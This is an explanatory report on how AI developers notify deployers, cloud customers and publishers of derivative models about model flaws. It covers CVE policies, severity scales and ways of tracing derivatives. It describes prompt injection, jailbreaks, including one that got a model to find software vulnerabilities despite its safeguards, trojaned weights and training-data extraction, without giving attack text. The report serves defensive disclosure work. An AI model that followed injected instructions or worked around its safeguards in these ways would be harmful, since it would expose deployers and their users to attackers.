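# Notifying downstream deployers and users of AI model vulnerabilities

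## What counts as a model flaw, and who depends on the model

Downstream notification means that the developer of an AI model tells the people and organisations that depend on the model that something is wrong with it. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and releases it, either as a hosted service or as weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Most of those who depend on the model directly are deployers, which are organisations that put the model, or a product built on it, into use, such as a bank with a customer-service assistant. Statutes define "deployer" in their own ways. Deployers also have users, whom the developer usually cannot identify.

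Software vendors usually handle vulnerability reports through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a practice that Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) trace back some thirty years in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. A researcher tells the vendor privately, the vendor gets time to prepare a fix, and the public hears afterwards. This process suits AI models poorly. Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so it is harder to decide which mistakes to disclose. The remedy may also be to retrain the model or redefine its purpose rather than to ship corrected code. Dempsey and Grotto, in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, complain that too many organisations adopting machine learning are oblivious to its vulnerabilities.

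### Flaws and vulnerabilities

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Intent means the purposes and uses the developer has stated, and scope means the boundaries of the model's operation, including its known limitations.

Whether a behavior counts as a flaw therefore depends largely on what the developer wrote down. If an image generator's stated aim is to produce pictures free of demographic bias, skewed pictures of doctors are a flaw. A successful prompt attack on a language model is not a flaw if the documentation warns that the model has no protections and that such attacks are out of scope. A developer could therefore shorten its list of flaws by promising less. To counter this, Cattell and colleagues propose fuller model cards (the documents that developers publish with their models), an outside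 panel for disputes, and a rule that extends the scope to any use that has become common.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw more broadly, as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Including implicit policies means that a behaviour can count as a flaw even if no written policy forbids it, but it also leaves more room for argument about which policies exist.

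Ordinary errors are different from flaws. A spam filter will miss some spam, so reporting one missed email helps little, and even thousands of misses may require only the next scheduled retraining. A simple method for getting any message past the filter is worth reporting, because the operator may have to change how the filter works.

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit. The classic definition, from the CVE programme that catalogues software vulnerabilities, requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. For AI models, it makes sense to count the defeat of a safeguard as well, though whether such a case earns a CVE identifier is a separate question. Many flaws involve no attacker. Cattell and colleagues imagine a model that an independent auditor has passed as unbiased and that later turns out to be biased against a group the auditor never examined. The people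 who use that model still need to know about the bias.

### What a recipient can do about each kind

Cattell and colleagues sort security reports by whether they concern the infrastructure around the model, the model's design, or its errors. Someone deciding what to tell customers needs a more practical classification, based on what customers could do about each problem.

Defects in the code that loads or serves a model are the easy case because that code is ordinary software with version numbers. Widely used machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow have had CVE entries like other software. Whoever runs the code installs the update, so customers of a hosted service only have to wait for the host to do it.

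A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, which the model then follows against its operator's wishes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, traces the weakness to applications combining their own trusted instructions with untrusted text in the model's input. It calls the hidden form indirect prompt injection, and uses "direct" for cases where the user types the hostile text. The deployer can limit the risk, since it decides what the model may read and which tools it may use. It also knows how serious an injection would be in its own product. An injection that would be serious in an assistant with access to email and a calendar may be harmless in a plain chatbot, and the developer often cannot tell which of the two a customer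 has built.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should refuse, and the attacker is the user. A deployer can filter inputs and outputs, and can watch for accounts that keep trying and close them. How much of this is worth doing depends on who the users are, so the answer may differ between a tool for forty employees and a public website. People who hold the weights can also remove the refusals by training, which Vassilev and colleagues call fine-tuning circumvention. A notice is little use against someone who removed the refusals on purpose.

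Sometimes an update makes a model worse in a harmful way, again with no attacker involved. The best remedy is a pinned version, a dated version that doesn't change and that customers can keep calling after newer ones appear, as long as the developer still serves it. Customers who never pinned a version may not know that anything changed. Cattell and colleagues point out that end users of hosted models cannot see version changes, and that nobody outside can reproduce a problem once the developer has fixed it.

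When a model leaks training data, most of the people notified have few options. In the 2023 "divergence attack", researchers got ChatGPT to output passages from its training data. They told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days. A deployer cannot remove data from a base model. But if its own customer records went into a fine-tuned model, it can withdraw that model and warn the people in the records.

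The last kind of flaw is tampered weights. An attacker who can alter a model's parameters can plant a trojan, a modification that does nothing until a particular signal appears in the input. Vassilev and colleagues note that the signal must be rare in normal use for the attack to work, so a deployer's ordinary testing will probably miss the trojan. The deployer has almost no way of discovering it without being told. Once told, it can stop using the file, get a clean copy and review what the tampered model produced.

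Most of these flaws have no complete fix. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine-learning vulnerabilities often fix only part of the problem and either cost money or reduce performance. It expected the work of defence to shift from vendors to users, and recommended that disclosures stress mitigations over patches and inform users as well as vendors.

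### Four routes from developer to user

The first route is the developer's own API, through which customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Only the developer can change the model, and each customer has an account with a contact address. OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a model before retiring it, usually with at least six months' notice for generally available models. These notices aren't about vulnerabilities, but they show that a developer can identify and contact the customers using a particular version. This contact list covers only account holders. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, Anthropic's model, which people also use through other companies' products, such as the coding tool Cursor. Having Cursor's address does not give Anthropic the addresses of Cursor's customers.

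A cloud platform resells access to other developers' models on its own infrastructure and under its own contract. One example is Bedrock, run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Bedrock's operators copy the model and the software that runs it into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees no logs, prompts or outputs. Correcting the model on the developer's own servers does not change the copy on Bedrock. Anthropic makes human review of prompts and outputs a condition of access to its Claude Fable 5 models, but according to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS does the reviewing and does not share the material with Anthropic.

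Anthropic requires new Bedrock customers to fill in a form. The version in AWS's *Request access to models* has fields for company name, website, intended users, industry and use case, but none for an email address or a security contact. One submission from an organisation's management account covers the accounts beneath it, and customers who use one particular endpoint skip the form.

Microsoft's arrangements are looser. Its *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, which covers the older version of its Foundry platform, states that Microsoft "might" share customers' contact information and usage volumes with a model's publisher so that the publisher can contact them, but does not promise this. Control of the model also varies. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, Anthropic runs the trained model there itself,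 so it can presumably change the model without waiting for Microsoft. For the OpenAI models that it sells directly, however, Microsoft does not make customers' prompts, outputs or training data available to OpenAI. A developer with two cloud partners may therefore need two different plans for the same flaw.

The third route is fine-tuning through the developer's service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains an adjusted copy of the model and hosts it for that customer alone. The developer knows exactly who these customers are, but it cannot easily know whether a flaw or its fix carries over to their copies. CSET observed that a vulnerability can be unique to one user's model even when many users started from the same base, so each customer has to test its own. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop new training jobs for existing customers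 on January 6, 2027. After that, a customer who finds a flaw in a fine-tuned model will be able to keep using it until its base model retires, but not to retrain it there. Microsoft has also fine-tuned OpenAI models for customers on its own platform, and those copies sit outside OpenAI's service.

Developers have the least control over a model when people download its weights. Anyone with the file can alter it, and the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot change copies already downloaded. Hugging Face, a hub for publishing and downloading models, hosts more than two million. Publishers there can restrict downloads to people who agree to share their username and email address, but this setting is off by default, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*. Hugging Face grants this access to individuals, not organisations, so the address on file may belong to an engineer who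 has since left. Many downloaders also publish derivative models, made from the original weights by fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation (training a second model on the first one's outputs). The original developer may know nothing about the people who download these derivatives.

### Notices, reports and the recipient's next move

A notice to deployers travels down these routes. It is easy to confuse with two kinds of report that do not go to deployers. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it to the developer, and the law may require a company to report a serious incident to an authority, as Article 73 of the EU AI Act does. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so a researcher who wants every affected party to know must write to each one. Their study concerns reports sent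 up to developers and other recipients, and the 49 experts they consulted came from developers, universities, incident databases, bug-bounty firms and similar organizations, with no separate category for companies that build on someone else's model.

A deployer that receives a notice can move to a corrected version of the model or switch off the feature that exposes the flaw. AWS's documentation includes a ready-made policy that a Bedrock customer can use to block a named model in every region. The deployer can also filter the model's inputs or outputs, and search its own logs for signs that somebody has already used the flaw. Searching logs is especially important on a platform like Bedrock, where the developer has no logs to search. Finally, the deployer can warn its own users, which in most cases nobody else can do.

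### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, with invented numbers, a developer has 40,000 API accounts. Another 15,000 customers reach its model only through two cloud platforms. The developer has also released the weights of one version, and other publishers have declared 3,000 models to be derivatives of it. The developer learns of a prompt injection that succeeds in 12% of attempts. A mitigation on its own servers cuts the success rate there to 2%.

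The mitigation cuts the attack's success rate from 12% to 2%, but an attacker can try more than once. If attempts succeed independently, the chance of at least one success in fifty falls from 99.8% (1 − 0.88^50) to about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). The rate for a single attempt is still 12% for customers of a cloud platform that runs its own copy of the model. For the derivatives, it could be higher or lower because their publishers have changed the model, and someone would have to test them to find out. The developer could email all 40,000 account holders tonight, but for many of the 15,000 it may have only a company name and a website, and for the publishers of the derivatives only a username on a model hub.

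## Deciding whether a flaw calls for a notice

Developers hear about more odd behaviour in their models than would be useful to pass on to customers. To decide which flaws call for a notice, a developer can ask, in this order, whether and how often it can reproduce the behaviour, whether a recipient could do anything about it, whether anyone is exploiting it, and whether the notice would help attackers.

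### Four questions

A model's output varies between attempts, so reproducing a flaw means measuring how often it occurs, whereas a software bug usually appears every time the conditions are right. The prompt injection in the invented example succeeds in 12% of attempts. A tester who tries it ten times has a 28% chance of seeing no successes, and may close the report as a false alarm. It takes 24 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and 149 once the mitigation has cut the rate to 2%. A developer that cannot reproduce a flaw has little to tell customers yet, but a low success rate is no reason to dismiss the flaw, because an attacker can automate the attempts.

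The rules for cataloguing software vulnerabilities offer a useful test of whether recipients can do anything about a flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the organisations that assign catalogue numbers should disclose a vulnerability publicly if it could cause significant harm, or if it "requires action or risk assessment" by anyone besides themselves and the supplier. Risk assessment matters a great deal for models. For example, a bank cannot repair the model behind its assistant, but it can decide to stop the assistant from reading incoming email for a month. Customers may also want to search their logs for the weeks before a fix, even if the developer has completely fixed the flaw on its own servers.

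Active exploitation is the strongest reason to notify people quickly. According to the CVE Program (2026), the security researcher Robert Hansen argued at a July 2026 forum on software bugs found by AI tools that attackers' behaviour is a better guide to priorities than the number of vulnerabilities. Active exploitation also triggers reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. But a model developer has no logs from Bedrock or from people running downloaded weights, so a lack of known exploitation is weak evidence that those users haven't been attacked.

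Whether a notice would help attackers too much is harder to judge for models than for software. A software notice usually comes with a patch. A jailbreak is often text that any reader can paste into a chat window, and the fix may be partial or months away. Anthropic endorses the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports, but that argument concerns software bugs and is weaker when no fix is available. Still, a notice can name the affected versions and recommend restrictions without printing the attack, so the risk of helping attackers should usually change the wording or timing of a notice and only rarely be a reason not to send one.

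### Why a CVE identifier is a poor trigger

Software companies already have a trigger for a notice in the CVE identifier, a public catalogue number for one vulnerability. Scanners and patching teams use it to find affected products and track the repair. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers, each within a stated scope.

The CVE catalogue works best when a flaw affects a distinct product and has a distinct fix. Each record must identify at least one affected product, using details such as its name, version and dates, and flaws that can be fixed independently get separate numbers. But a hosted model may change without its customers seeing a new version, and it is unclear whether cutting an attack's success rate from 12% to 2% counts as a fix. If a fix is incomplete, the CVE Program's rules let a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) treat the remaining flaw as a new vulnerability or keep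 the old number.

Under these rules, a CNA must not refuse a number solely because the technology is AI or runs in the cloud, and if it cannot decide after a good-faith effort, it should lean towards assigning one. But a way of evading detection generally does not count as a vulnerability unless the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. Many safeguards against misuse are detectors, so a jailbreak that evades one will often not count as a vulnerability.

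OpenAI's own CVE assignment policy, dated November 2025, is narrower. OpenAI (2025) commits to assigning CVE numbers to important, exploitable vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including those that users must act to resolve. It generally doesn't assign them to problems on its servers. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate channels. It also excludes vulnerabilities discovered through OpenAI's standard internal security processes. A jailbreak of a hosted model that OpenAI's own staff find is therefore excluded for three reasons.

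Leaving out server-side problems makes some sense, since customers have no patch to install, but other companies have decided differently. According to the CVE Program (2024), Google announced "No Action" CVEs for cloud vulnerabilities, modelled on an earlier Microsoft initiative. These entries at least give customers a record of what they were exposed to.

Anthropic became a CNA on July 28, 2026. *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that its scope is vulnerabilities in software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. "Services" sounds broader than OpenAI's practice, but it is unclear whether the term includes a model's behaviour. The CVEs linked to Anthropic's products so far suggest the conventional reading, that it does not. The security company Expel tracks 50 CVEs associated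 with Claude, and the three it ranks highest are all in the coding tool Claude Code, each with a version that fixes it. Anthropic also uses its models to find bugs in other companies' software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* covers discoveries of that kind, not flaws in the models themselves.

The CVE Program has been trying to decide which AI cases should get a CVE number. Its AI Working Group ran a survey on the question, and the results were "surprisingly mixed" (CVE Program, 2025). By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations releasing AI-enabled products, covering prompt injection and bugs in the code that loads saved models. The group stressed that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025).

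NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the fullest argument for this position. NVIDIA compares a model to a database. When an attacker extracts data by slipping commands into a web form, the database is working as designed, and the fault lies in the application that passed the commands along. Similarly, a model that responds to a hostile prompt is doing what it was trained to do, and the application should have controlled access or checked the input. NVIDIA would give a model its own CVE number only if the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the problem is specific enough to that model that a number would help users find and fix it. It thinks either condition is almost never met. The main exception is a model deliberately backdoored through poisoned training data, because the poisoned weights are a particular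 file that people can track.

This works well when the fault is in the application itself. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre, lists a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing code, that let an attacker extract the contents of private issues. The entry gives the affected version ranges, so a company running GitLab can check whether it needs to upgrade. The GCVE database has a similar entry for Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, where a crafted prompt could bypass the human consent step. Installing version 0.8.5 or later fixes the flaw.

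However, a CVE number for one application doesn't cover others built on the same model. In the running example, the same injection might work against thousands of products, and under NVIDIA's approach someone would have to find and report it in each one. Many would never get a number, because the CVE rules advise against assigning them to products that were never publicly available, such as a bank's internal assistant. Deployers would then receive no tracked notice of a weakness they all share. Zafran, a security vendor, argues that AI problems take longer to fix after discovery because they lack CVE-like identifiers.

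Whether a flaw calls for a notice depends heavily on whether deployers can use the model safely. When one product is vulnerable because it relies on another product's functionality, the CVE rules call for a separate number for each known vulnerable implementation if that functionality can be used securely. If it can't, all of them must share a single number. NVIDIA's position assumes that developers can protect an application by building it carefully. That is plausible for a chatbot with no tools, but much less so for an assistant whose whole job is to read strangers' emails and act on them. NVIDIA's second question can also have the opposite answer. If one model version is unusually vulnerable to prompt injection and another is not, a CVE number for the weak version would help customers find the problem and switch versions.

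A developer that waited for a CVE identifier before writing to its customers would hardly ever write to them about the model itself.

### Which reports vendors accept

A developer has to learn about a flaw before it can warn anyone, and many vendors don't invite reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, USENIX Security 2026) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. It classed 46 vendors as proactive because they clarify how they treat AI vulnerabilities, 115 as silent on the subject and 103 as restrictive. The restrictive group includes vendors with no policy at all, so the label makes outright refusal look more common than it is.

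The 2025 preprint *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* covers the vendors in nine product lists published by the market-analysis firm Gartner. The researchers searched bug-bounty platforms, security contact files and the companies' websites, and found 168 policy documents. For the 48 vendors that mentioned AI, they coded which kinds of problem each policy accepted or excluded.

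| Type of problem | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense. Vendors readily accept reports about threats to their data and intellectual property, and are warier of complaints about a model's output. Among the reasons for exclusions, Piao and colleagues found eight cases of too little demonstrable impact, seven of expected behaviour, five of poor reproducibility, four of low risk and two of problems that the vendor could not patch. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and fully preventing them may be infeasible.

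It makes sense to ask whether a flaw can be reproduced and how serious its impact is. But the lack of a patch is a poor reason to drop a report, because deployers' own precautions matter most when no patch exists. A jailbreak confined to one user's session may also matter more to a deployer whose assistant can issue refunds than to the vendor that supplied the model.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 AI incidents and 260 academic articles, and concluded that vendors may lag behind research and real-world incidents in addressing these vulnerabilities. Their study covers which reports vendors accept, but a company could decline to pay for jailbreak reports and still warn its customers about a serious jailbreak.

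### Scoring the severity of jailbreaks

In June 2026, a disagreement over one jailbreak led to the suspension of two AI models. Amazon researchers had got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic gives its side in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reporting that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities in its tests. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, which stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic then began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

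The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four things and adds up the scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or offensive tasks the technique works on.
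- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If capability gain is zero, the assessment stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the developer cannot deploy a mitigation soon.

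Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a reasonable way to measure what attackers gain. It also favours Anthropic's account of the June episode, since a bypass that other models can match would score low on capability gain.

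The scale has two limitations for deciding whether to notify deployers. It covers only cyber misuse, so a jailbreak that made a bank's assistant insult customers would presumably rate CJS-0, though the bank would want to know about it. It also leaves out where the model is running, although the harm from a jailbreak, like that from a prompt injection, depends on what the product can do. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* criticizes this omission by analogy with CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities, which likewise leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and how exposed a given system is. In its June post, Anthropic promised to notify government counterparts of significant jailbreaks, but made no such promise to customers.

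The other main proposal is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8, from the security non-profit OWASP. It covers a wider range of problems, including data poisoning and misaligned agents, and focuses first on systems that act on their own. Resilient Cyber favors having a neutral body such as OWASP own any jailbreak scale, because companies would otherwise be grading flaws in their own products. Its author discloses being a founding member of the OWASP project.

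### Three cases

In the running example, the developer has measured the injection's success rate, so the flaw is reproducible. API customers can search their logs for attacks from before the mitigation. Publishers of derivatives and customers of a cloud platform that runs its own copy of the model have more reason to act, because the mitigation does not reach them. The developer cannot rule out attacks outside its own servers. The flaw therefore calls for a notice to all three groups. The notice should omit the attack text, because it would help attackers and recipients can take most precautions without it. The flaw probably won't get a CVE identifier. The released weights are the best candidate for one because they are a fixed product that people download, but the working group and NVIDIA would both look first to the applications.

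Suppose the developer learns of a jailbreak that succeeds nine times in ten, that no filter reliably catches and that will take months to train out. Its reliability distinguishes it from the general fact that jailbreaks exist, which does not warrant a notice. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev of NIST has published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. A deployer can still respond to this jailbreak by admitting only known users, removing the model's access to dangerous tools or switching the feature off, though for most low-risk products those steps would not be worthwhile.

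Here the decision depends on whether the technique is public or being exploited. If it is secret and no one appears to be using it, writing to 40,000 accounts would reveal that a reliable jailbreak exists, while most recipients could do little about it. The developer has good reason to warn only the deployers with the most at stake and set a date for reconsidering, though this leaves everyone else with a risk they don't know about. Once the technique is public or attackers are using it, secrecy offers little protection, and the developer should tell everyone.

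The third case is a bug in a library that loads model files. Some file formats can carry executable code, so a malicious file can take over the computer that opens it. The bug is easy to reproduce, and the remedy is to update the library or switch to a safer format. It also fits the CVE system. NVIDIA assigns this kind of bug to the framework that loads the model, and all products with the same vulnerable code share one CVE number. If the developer discovers the bug and both it and the library's supplier are CNAs, the CVE Program's rules require the developer to notify the supplier and give it the first chance to assign the number. Once the supplier has released a fix, the developer should tell everyone it can reach who downloaded its weights the CVE number and which library version is safe. Customers who use only the developer's API don't need to install anything.

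## Finding everyone who is affected

How a developer builds a list of people to notify depends on how they reach the model. It can find API customers in its own records. For customers who use the model through a cloud platform, it has to ask the platform to search its records. For released weights, it can look up which publishers have named its model as the parent of theirs, but this misses everyone who hasn't done so.

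### API accounts

The developer works out which versions of the model have the flaw, then searches its usage logs for every account that called one of them. The search should go back to the release of the oldest affected version, since attackers may have known about the flaw long before anyone reported it. Some of the customers it finds will have since switched models or closed their accounts, but they may still need to check their own logs for attacks. If the developer deletes usage logs after a few months, it will have to write to every account that was open during the period the deleted logs covered.

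The developer may also be able to tell from its logs which accounts gave the model tools to use or documents to read. These customers are most at risk from prompt injection, so the developer should check that it has a working contact address for each of them. The address on an account often belongs to whoever set up the billing, who may not know what the product does.

One account can also cover many products. Some organisations send all their requests through a gateway, a program that sits between their applications and the model providers, so the developer may see a single customer where there are thirty applications. The customer can use the gateway's logs to find out which applications called the affected model, but only if the notice gives the exact model name and dates.

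### Customers of a cloud platform

The developer can't search a cloud platform's customer list, but it can give the platform the affected model names, versions and dates, and ask it to find the affected customers and forward the notice. Whether the platform has to do so depends on their contract. The developer's own records are a poor substitute. For example, Anthropic's form for new Bedrock customers has no email field.

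A platform that won't share its customers' names may still share counts. The developer should ask how many customers used the affected model and how many of them the platform notified. Without both numbers, the developer cannot tell whether the notice reached most of them or hardly any.

### Declared derivatives on a model hub

On Hugging Face, publishers can name a model's parent in a metadata tag. The developer of a vulnerable model can look up every model that names it as the parent, then every model that names one of those, and so on until there are no more. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to draw family trees for the whole hub, which had 1.86 million models at the time.

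A developer that looked only for direct derivatives of its model could miss most of the model's descendants. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 declared derivatives, of which only 18 came directly from IBM's model. Five of the 18 were fine-tuned versions, and the rest were quantizations, compressed copies that use less precise numbers to save memory. Only two of the 18 had derivatives of their own, and the other 128 models descended from those two. Some family trees on the hub are nearly 40 generations deep.

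If a publisher doesn't name a model's parent, the search misses that model and everything below it, which can be many models in a tree this deep. One of the two Granite derivatives has many more descendants than the other, so if its publisher had left out the tag, IBM would have missed a large part of the family.

It is unclear how many derivatives are missing in this way. Laufer and colleagues count only relationships recorded on Hugging Face, and acknowledge that many related models may have no recorded link. Their comparison of licences covers 320,065 links between parent and child models, about one for every six models on the hub. Many of the other models are presumably originals, but an original and a derivative with no declared parent look the same in the metadata.

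The family trees also leave out some related models whose users a developer would want to warn. They include models made through fine-tuning, quantization, merging and adapters (small sets of extra weights that work alongside an unchanged base model), but not distillation. Different sizes of the same model often count as separate families, as with the 0.5-billion and 1.8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5. If a flaw comes from training data that several sizes share, the developer has to search each size's family separately.

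The developer might find some undeclared derivatives by comparing their weights with the original model's, since a quantized or lightly fine-tuned copy should still resemble the original. The developer could narrow the search to models with the same architecture and size but would still have to download and compare a lot of files.

A developer might instead use its licence to require people who build on its model to declare the parent or pass on notices, but there is reason to doubt that this would work. Google's Gemma licence restricts how people may use the model and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Yet when a Gemma derivative has a different licence from its parent, the new licence is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's restrictions on use. Across the hub, parent and child have different licences in 15% of the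 links that Laufer and colleagues examined.

Once the developer has a list of models, it still has to contact their publishers. The model cards may not help much, because a derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". The developer may have to rely on whatever contact method the hub provides.

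### Whether a derivative inherits the flaw

Publishers of derivatives need the notice if their models might still have the flaw, and how they made the derivative gives a rough idea of how likely that is. Quantization stores the same trained weights less precisely, and an adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so a flaw in the base model will probably carry over, though it may appear more or less often. Fine-tuning changes the weights and could make the flaw better or worse. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, so its effect is harder to predict.

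Laufer and colleagues found that related models are more alike than random pairs, and that two models fine-tuned from the same parent are more like each other than like the parent. This isn't evidence that models inherit flaws, because the study compared metadata and model cards, which cover things like licence, language and task. Two models can have identical tags and respond quite differently to the same injection. CSET also warns that a vulnerability can be unique to one user's model. Longpre and colleagues describe flaws that spread through fine-tuning as a subject for future work on their reporting system.

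The developer therefore has to test derivatives, but a random sample of the 3,000 in the running example can show whether the flaw is common. Twenty-four attempts on a model are usually enough to reveal the injection at its original 12% rate. If one derivative in twenty has the flaw at that rate, testing 62 derivatives 24 times each (1,488 attempts) would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that is affected. Sampling fine-tuned, merged and quantized models separately would be better, since the flaw may be common in one group and rare in another.

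A derivative can pass this test and still be vulnerable. If fine-tuning had cut the attack's success rate to 2%, the derivative would probably withstand all 24 attempts, but an attacker who tried a few hundred times would almost certainly get through. The developer should therefore notify every publisher it can find, since an unnecessary notice takes up only some of a publisher's time and a short test, while a missing one leaves all its users exposed. The notice should include the results for each type of derivative so that publishers can judge their risk.

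### Software inside other products

Flaws in the software around a model create a different problem, because the people exposed may not know they use the software. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway of the kind described above, with almost 100,000 downloads a month. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security company Check Point found two vulnerabilities in it, CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823. Anyone with an account on a vulnerable installation could take over the gateway, which typically stores an organisation's keys for every AI provider it uses. The causes were ordinary software mistakes, including a missing permission check. Version 1.83.9 fixed both vulnerabilities.

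A bank that installed LiteLLM itself can update it. But if the bank bought a finished assistant that its supplier built with LiteLLM, the bank may never have heard of LiteLLM, and LiteLLM's maintainers have no way of knowing that the bank uses it. Only the supplier can work out that the bank is affected, and only if it keeps track of what is in its own product.

A bill of materials is meant to solve this problem. For an AI product, it is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software inside. *How does the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) apply to AI systems?* (Garberding, 2026) compares the two main formats. CycloneDX, which OWASP maintains, has covered machine-learning models since June 2023. Its fields include a model's architecture, training configuration, datasets and performance. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added AI and dataset profiles in April 2024, with fields for training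 methods, data handling, known limitations and energy use.

When an advisory arrives, a deployer with a bill of materials can search it for the model or library named and find out for itself whether it is affected. For the search to work, the developer has to use the same names and version numbers in the advisory as appear in the bill of materials.

The lists can be poor. Garberding used an OWASP tool to generate one for Meta's Llama 3.1. The list gave the training datasets as "for" and "an", and the technical limitations as "of Liability", apparently fragments of text the tool picked up by mistake. But it also contained a model name, a version and a Hugging Face identifier. A deployer could use those to match the model to an advisory, even though the rest would be useless for judging the model's risks.

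Hosted models are harder to list. If a product calls a model by a general name and the provider later changes which model that name refers to, the bill of materials will be out of date even though nobody has changed the product. Calling a pinned version avoids this.

### Saying whether a product is affected

A bill of materials shows that a product contains a component, but the product may never use the vulnerable part of that component. A supplier can clarify this with a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which records whether a product is affected by a given vulnerability, unaffected, already fixed or still under investigation. The supplier of the bank's assistant could state that the assistant uses an old version of LiteLLM and is affected, or that the supplier has already updated it.

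Customers then have to find these statements, which may be scattered across many suppliers' websites. In April 2026, the CVE Program began a pilot that lets suppliers add a section to the CVE record of a vulnerability in someone else's component (*CVE Announce*, 2026). The section identifies the supplier's product and states how it relates to the component and whether it is affected, or links to a statement elsewhere. Security teams could then spend less time asking suppliers whether they are affected, and vulnerability scanners might raise fewer false alarms.

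The existing record format had no fields for this information, so the CVE Program tested changes to it in a pilot. By May, Cisco, HeroDevs, Microsoft, Oracle, Red Hat and Siemens could add statements to public records. The pilot was due to run until July, followed by a formal review in August to help decide whether to continue it.

The CVE Program's pilot, which lets suppliers add statements to an existing CVE record, is promising for flaws like those in LiteLLM, where one component ends up in many products. It is much less useful for flaws in models, because a supplier can add a statement only if the original flaw has a CVE record, and flaws in a model's behaviour rarely get one. The CVE Program also limited the pilot to suppliers that are CVE Numbering Authorities. There were 502 authorities of all kinds in March 2026, while many publishers of derivatives on Hugging Face are individuals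 or small teams. Matching products to vulnerabilities is difficult even for ordinary software. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026) records participants' complaints that gaps in product mapping and identifiers cause confusion downstream.

### Routing reports by tag

Some flaws affect several developers' models at once, so the people to warn include other companies' customers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, recommends that developers set up disclosure programmes to coordinate the handling of these flaws. In their survey of reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

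In FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, a researcher fills in one form and tags the affected model. The system uses the tags to suggest recipients, such as the model's developer, security coordinators and incident databases, and sends the report to those the researcher selects. The reports are machine-readable, so recipients can feed them into their existing tools. The researcher can also download the report and send it privately, and the system keeps no copy by default.

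FLARE-AI could also help developers work out whom to notify. Developers told the team that they need to know the model's version and how the researcher accessed it, for example through the API or another company's product. Most existing forms collect only the model's name. If a researcher reports finding a flaw through a cloud platform, the developer knows that the platform's customers may need a warning.

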